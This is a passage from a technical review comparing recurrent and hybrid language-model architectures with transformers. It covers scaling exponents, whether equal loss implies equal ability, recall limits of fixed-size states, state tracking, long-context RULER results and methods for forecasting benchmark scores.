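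RWKV is also limited by the size of its state, which the formula leaves out. The total size of RWKV-7's state, S, is proportional to width times depth (mℓ), so it grows as N^(2/3) if both grow as N^(1/3). If forgetting adds a loss proportional to 1/S^σ at a fixed text length, that loss falls as 1/N^(2σ/3). No study has measured σ. If it is more than one half, the loss from forgetting shrinks faster than the other size penalties and RWKV keeps the transformer's exponent. If it is less than one half, forgetting eventually dominates and the exponent falls.

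| Theory | Prediction for RWKV's exponents | Prediction for the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | same as a transformer's on the same text | constant |
| Quantization model with expressive power | the same, but A, B and possibly E differ | constant if E is shared, otherwise changes with scale |
| General mechanisms | the same, if layers average their errors and forgetting adds no slower term | constant |
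| Computational depth | may differ if RWKV uses a different share of its layers as it gets deeper | may grow or shrink |

The theories don't predict which architecture will perform better. RWKV-7's ability to track changing states that a transformer cannot should lower its coefficients, but its fixed-size state should raise them by making exact recall harder.

A constant multiplier fits the only matched RWKV-4 comparison poorly, because the gap in nats barely shrank as compute grew. In the extended quantization model, either a higher loss floor or a slow forgetting term would explain this. To tell these apart, researchers would need runs over at least three orders of magnitude, with both architectures tuned at every size and losses recorded by position in the text. If forgetting is the cause, the gap should be largest late in each passage, and a bigger state at the same compute should narrow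 it.

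## How to check that equal loss means equal ability

Most of the evidence on architectures so far concerns average loss. Using it to choose a model assumes that a recurrent or hybrid model with the same loss as a transformer can do the same tasks. Experiments mostly support this assumption for short, ordinary tasks. It fails for tasks that require exact recall from a long text, where recurrent models can be much worse than transformers with the same loss. Recurrent models can also be better than those transformers at tasks that involve keeping track of changes.

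### Equal loss on the same text

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *LLMs on the Line*. They trained Llama-style transformers and Mamba models of about 420 million parameters, each on up to 8.4 billion tokens from one of three text collections. They added smaller and larger models and public models from other groups, for a total of more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training).

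For each checkpoint, they measured the loss on general text and a test loss. The test loss counts only the correct answers to benchmark questions, for example from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. They then fitted a curve for each combination of architecture, tokenizer and training text:

test loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the irreducible losses on the two kinds of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. If a given text loss were worth more in one architecture than in another, the two would lie on different curves. In fact, Mamba and the transformers lay on nearly the same one. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot, while model size, context length and optimizer settings hardly mattered. The largest models trained from scratch, compared after about 8 billion tokens, show the pattern:

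| Training text | Loss on that text, transformer | Loss on that text, Mamba | Test loss, transformer | Test loss, Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 2.90 | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| C4 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 4.78 | 4.75 |

The match is very good on two of the three collections. On the third, FineWeb-Edu, Mamba did better than its text loss suggests, mostly because of school science questions. On ARC-Easy, the easier set of these questions, its test loss was 0.46 lower than the transformer's. Cutting Mamba from 421 to 368 million parameters raised its loss on the same questions by only 0.15. The effect of architecture is therefore small compared with that of the training text, but not always compared with that of model size.

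Lourie and colleagues base their method for small-scale experiments on this result. They assume that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities if their perplexity is equal. This goes further than the evidence, which comes from short questions and models that read at most 3,076 tokens at a time. Test loss is also not the same as accuracy. For example, one Mamba model never beat guessing on the harder science questions, although its test loss followed the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mention a 2024 study in which adding layers during training changed the relationship between perplexity and accuracy, so Chen and colleagues' growing transformers would need a separate check.

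### What an average can hide

Two models with the same average loss can have different losses on individual tokens, as Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. Suppose one token in a hundred repeats a detail from much earlier in the text. A transformer gives the right token a probability of 0.8, and a recurrent model that has lost the detail gives it 0.02. The recurrent model's loss on that token is ln(0.8/0.02) = 3.7 nats higher, which adds 0.037 nats to its average. If its loss on each of the other 99 tokens is 0.037 nats lower than the transformer's, the two averages are equal, but only the transformer can look up the detail.

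For comparison, Olmo Hybrid's average loss was only about 0.034 nats lower than Olmo 3's. A model could have an advantage of that size and still be seriously worse at recall.

### Why a fixed state cannot copy every text

Suppose a recurrent model reads n tokens and then has to repeat them exactly. After reading, its only information about the text is in its state. If two different texts produce the same state, the model gives the same output for both, so at least one copy is wrong. The model therefore needs a different state for each possible text.

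A state of m numbers with b bits each can take 2^(mb) different values. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n texts of length n. Perfect copying therefore requires

2^(mb) ≥ V^n, and so n ≤ mb/log₂V

The limit applies to any recurrent model, however well trained. A transformer escapes it because its stored keys and values grow with the text.

This limit is very high for actual models. At 16 bits per number, the state of one Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid holds 8.8 million bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, so the layer could in principle hold about 530,000 random tokens.

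Recurrent models fail much earlier because of how they store things. In linear attention, reading the state with the key of item j returns

v_j + the sum over all other items i of (k_j · k_i) × v_i

The second part is interference from the other items stored in the state. It is zero only if all the keys are at right angles to each other, and with d channels at most d keys can be. For random keys of length 1, the overlap k_j · k_i is typically about 1/√d, so with n items stored, the interference is roughly √(n/d) times as large as a single value. In Olmo Hybrid, d is 96, so with plain linear attention the interference in one head would be as large as the value being retrieved after about 100 items. Gated DeltaNet reduces the interference by correcting old entries, and a network can spread items over many heads and layers, but the state still fills up long before it reaches the limit calculated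 by counting bits.

### Recall in practice

Three studies from 2024, as summarised by Merrill and colleagues, documented the weakness in trained models. Jelassi and colleagues found that recurrent models struggle to copy long sequences. Arora and colleagues attributed most of the loss gap between linear recurrent models and transformers to differences in recall from the context. Waleffe and colleagues found that hybrids with some attention layers copy very well.

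A later paper, *Scaling up the State Size of RNN LLMs for Long-Context Scenarios* (Liu, Gao and Chen, 2025), tests how much a larger state helps. It enlarges the keys and queries inside each head of Gated DeltaNet, which multiplies the state by up to 16 with few extra parameters. The longest text from which the models could recall an item grew almost in proportion to the state, as the limit from counting bits does.

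At 1.5 billion parameters, making the state eight times larger raised the average score on three tests of extracting facts from documents by 11.7 percentage points. Using the same number of extra parameters for more layers raised it by 3.8 points. On the test with the longest documents (up to 2,723 tokens), a 454-million-parameter model with the larger state beat an ordinary model with 1.47 billion parameters.

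On common-sense questions, the two uses of extra parameters gave nearly the same result, with a difference of 0.2 points at the smaller size. Testing only short questions would therefore have made state size look almost unimportant. But a larger state also reduces the memory advantage of recurrence. With the 16-fold enlargement, the model's state takes as much memory as a transformer uses on average over a text of 2,048 tokens.

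Falcon Mamba, a public recurrent model without attention, shows how far recall can fall behind. It has 7 billion parameters and saw about as many tokens as Olmo 3 7B, though from a different collection of text. Merrill and colleagues tested both on RULER, a set of artificial tasks that require finding and combining items in long texts:

| Text length, tokens | Falcon Mamba | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
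| 4,000 | 68.2 | 94.9 |
| 8,000 | 49.0 | 91.2 |
| 16,000 | 23.8 | 84.1 |
| 32,000 | 4.7 | 78.3 |
| 64,000 | 0.0 | 67.8 |

In the same evaluation, Falcon Mamba beat Olmo 3 by 4 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and by 12 points on LAMBADA. Different training data may explain part of these differences, but it is very unlikely to explain a fall to zero.

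### Tracking changes

Recurrence also helps a model track a sequence of changes, an advantage that average loss may not show. Suppose a coin lies under one of five cups and someone swaps pairs of cups many times. To find the coin, a model has to apply the swaps in order. Tracking variables that a program reassigns is the same kind of problem.

RWKV-7 can follow any number of swaps because it is recurrent and can update its state once per swap. A transformer probably cannot, because it has to work out the result in a fixed number of layers. It can overcome this limit by writing down the intermediate positions, since each written token becomes new input.

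Not every recurrent model can do this either. Mamba has the same theoretical limit as a transformer, but some versions of DeltaNet do not. In DeltaNet, the difference comes from how strongly an update removes old content. For example, if a state holds the numbers 6 and 2 and a key picks out the difference between them, removing that difference once leaves 4 and 4, which erases their order. Removing it twice gives 2 and 6, which swaps them. Olmo Hybrid doubles the strength of removal to allow such swaps.

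Merrill and colleagues trained small models on short programs to test the theory. Gated DeltaNet with doubled removal tracked up to 128 swaps almost perfectly, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. Without the doubling, Gated DeltaNet scored 22%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

The transformer was nearly perfect at looking up one bit in a list. Gated DeltaNet got 83% right with 64 bits and 68% with 128, where guessing gives 50%. A 16-by-16 state matrix of 16-bit numbers can hold 4,096 bits, so capacity cannot explain these errors. The model had not learned to store the list cleanly. When the program swapped the positions before the lookup, only the hybrid with doubled removal stayed essentially perfect at every difficulty.

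But the doubling hardly affects loss. At about 1 billion parameters, the hybrid scored 0.669 bits per byte with it and 0.667 without it. So two designs with nearly equal loss can differ greatly in what they can learn. The tracking results come from models trained specifically on these programs, though, and nobody has shown that the two language models differ as much.

### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

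The best test at a realistic size is again the pair of 7-billion-parameter Olmo models, where equal loss did not mean equal ability. Olmo Hybrid matched the web-text loss of Olmo 3, a transformer, with 35% fewer tokens, but matched its MMLU score with 49% fewer. The hybrid therefore reached the same MMLU score while its loss was still higher than Olmo 3's final loss.

At the end of pretraining, Olmo Hybrid had the lower loss but didn't score higher in every subject. It led by 3.7 points in mathematics and by 3.4 to 3.6 in multiple-choice questions, but trailed by 2.5 in code and 1.7 in open question answering. After a further stage of training on selected text, it led in all five areas. The hybrid had slightly different data and a larger batch size in that stage, so architecture may not be the only reason.

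On long texts, the method for extending the context matters as much as the architecture. Both models started with shorter texts and then trained on long ones. Olmo 3 used YaRN, which rescales the signals that encode a token's position. The released Olmo Hybrid used DroPE, which removes those signals, on the theory that the recurrent layers already keep track of order. Merrill and colleagues also trained a version of the hybrid with YaRN. The RULER scores are:

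| Text length, tokens | Olmo 3, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

At 64,000 tokens, the released hybrid leads the transformer by 14.1 points, but by only 6.0 when both models use YaRN. Merrill and colleagues did not try DroPE on the transformer, which might also have gained from it. Olmo 3 also uses sliding windows in most of its layers, so a transformer with full attention in every layer might have done better. Still, these results show that a hybrid with attention in a quarter of its layers need not have Falcon Mamba's recall problems.

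The advantage became less consistent after both models received the same training on instructions and preferences. Olmo Hybrid still led by 4.5 points on MMLU but scored 10.2 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 20.4 for Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the training examples, chosen for Olmo 3, suited the hybrid less well. The hybrid's scores also dropped sharply with the wrong software settings, probably because rounding errors build up as the state passes from token to token.

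### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax gives the best-known account of a weakness that appeared late. Its model MiniMax-Text-01 combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, but its successor M2 uses full attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gives the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

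The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on MMLU, on two reasoning and mathematics tests and on LongBench, a long-text benchmark. Small hybrids had also looked as good. The team saw clear deficits only at a larger scale, in complex multi-hop reasoning, where the model must combine several facts in steps that each depend on the last. It designed tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. But Sun could not say whether those tests would still predict real performance at an even larger scale. The hybrid's other drawbacks were immature software and sensitivity to low numerical precision.

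MiniMax published neither scores nor losses for this comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how large the deficits were or whether a careful look at the loss would have revealed them. The account also covers only one kind of linear attention. Kimi K3 and the Qwen hybrids use newer recurrent layers that correct old entries in their memory, and their developers kept these layers at large scale.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) does give figures for another alternative, a hybrid of full attention and sliding-window layers. No recurrence is involved, but the results show how little the usual benchmarks reveal:

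| Test | Full attention | Hybrid with sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, extracting frequent words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, extracting frequent words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into a rare language from a supplied text | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The hybrid started from a model already trained with full attention. Sun suspects that the heads used for recall had formed early and could no longer adapt, so a hybrid trained from scratch might do better. MiniMax is still exploring attention that needs less compute. In May 2026, one of its research leads posted a diagram of a sparse design, which applies attention to selected parts of the text, according to Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026).

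A theorem seems to explain the multi-hop problem. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, study a task with L successive lookups. A transformer with L + 1 full-attention layers can solve it, but a hybrid with L − 1 full-attention layers cannot, even with an enormous number of linear-attention layers in between. The proof covers RWKV, Mamba and Gated DeltaNet.

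However, it applies only when the text length n satisfies

Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L+2))

where H is the number of heads, d their width and p the number of bits per value. For 32 heads of width 128 with 16 bits, Hdp is 65,536. With L = 2, n would have to be at least 65,536^1024, a number with more than 4,900 digits. The theorem supports the intuition that linear layers cannot replace attention layers in a chain of lookups, but it doesn't predict a failure at any length that a real model will read.

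### Forecasting benchmark scores

Even within one architecture, predicting the loss well does not guarantee predicting a benchmark score well. Researchers usually forecast the loss from compute, then convert it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to smaller models. According to Lourie and colleagues, an earlier study from 2025 found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On others, scores may jump suddenly, fall with scale, or fall first and then rise. With Delphi, for example, the GSM8K forecast was off by 13 points even though the loss forecast was excellent.

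Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and forecast accuracy Q directly from compute C:

−ln Q = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they rescale Q so that random guessing scores zero. If α is 0.3, ten times more compute halves −ln Q, so successive tenfold increases take accuracy from 6% to 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. Under this formula, accuracy rises slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levels off.

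They fitted it to dense transformers trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and used it to forecast the benchmark scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on simple science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the direct method was off by 1.5 points on average and the two-step methods by 4.4 to 4.7. The two-step curves often fitted the smaller runs better, but errors from the first step grew in the second. All these forecasts cover a much shorter range than those for Delphi's loss.

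Hu and colleagues replace the formula with a small neural network. The network predicts the later benchmark scores in a training run from the first 20% of the run, using data that include the scores so far and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 points for the usual S-shaped curves, even though Hu and colleagues gave those curves the true future loss. Because the network needs data from the start of a run, it can't forecast a larger model's scores before that model's training starts.

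Hu and colleagues found that, on eight of ten well-known benchmarks, a version of their network given only past scores did better than one also given the average loss. When they applied the S-shaped curves to Pythia and Olmo Hybrid, the error was about four times as high as on new runs of the kind used to fit the curves. Pythia is a transformer, so recurrence cannot be the only cause. The change of training text is a more likely cause, which agrees with the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues.

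Forecasts are typically off by 2 to 5 points. When two architectures differ by 3 or 4 points, as Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 do, researchers have to measure which one scores higher because forecasts are too imprecise to show it.

### Tests to run beside a loss comparison

The most useful comparison is between checkpoints with equal loss on the same text, rather than between models with equal size or equal training. Any remaining difference in ability is then one that the loss did not reveal. The tests below are cheap enough for small models:

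| Test | What to vary | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Loss by position, and on tokens that repeat an earlier phrase | Distance from the earlier phrase | Forgetting that the average hides |
| Copying random tokens | Length, doubled until the model fails | Too small a state |
| Looking up one item in a list | Number of items | Interference between stored items |
| Following swaps among five objects | Number of swaps | Poor state tracking |
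| Swapping positions, then looking one up | Both numbers together | Failure to combine tracking with recall |
| Questions that need several lookups in a row | Number of steps | Weak multi-hop reasoning |
| RULER | Length, from 4,000 tokens to the longest the model supports | Loss of recall in long texts |

Researchers should repeat the multi-step and long-text tests at three or more model sizes, because MiniMax's small hybrids did not show the problems that appeared in larger ones. They should extend the context by the same method in both architectures and report the size of the recurrent state. Repeating the tests after instruction training, with the state stored at high precision, would reveal problems like those Olmo Hybrid had on AIME.

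The test also needs enough questions. If two models each score around 50% on n independent questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.7/√n. It therefore takes about 5,000 questions for a 2-point difference to be twice the standard error. Few published benchmarks are that large, but a program can generate any number of copying, lookup and swapping questions.
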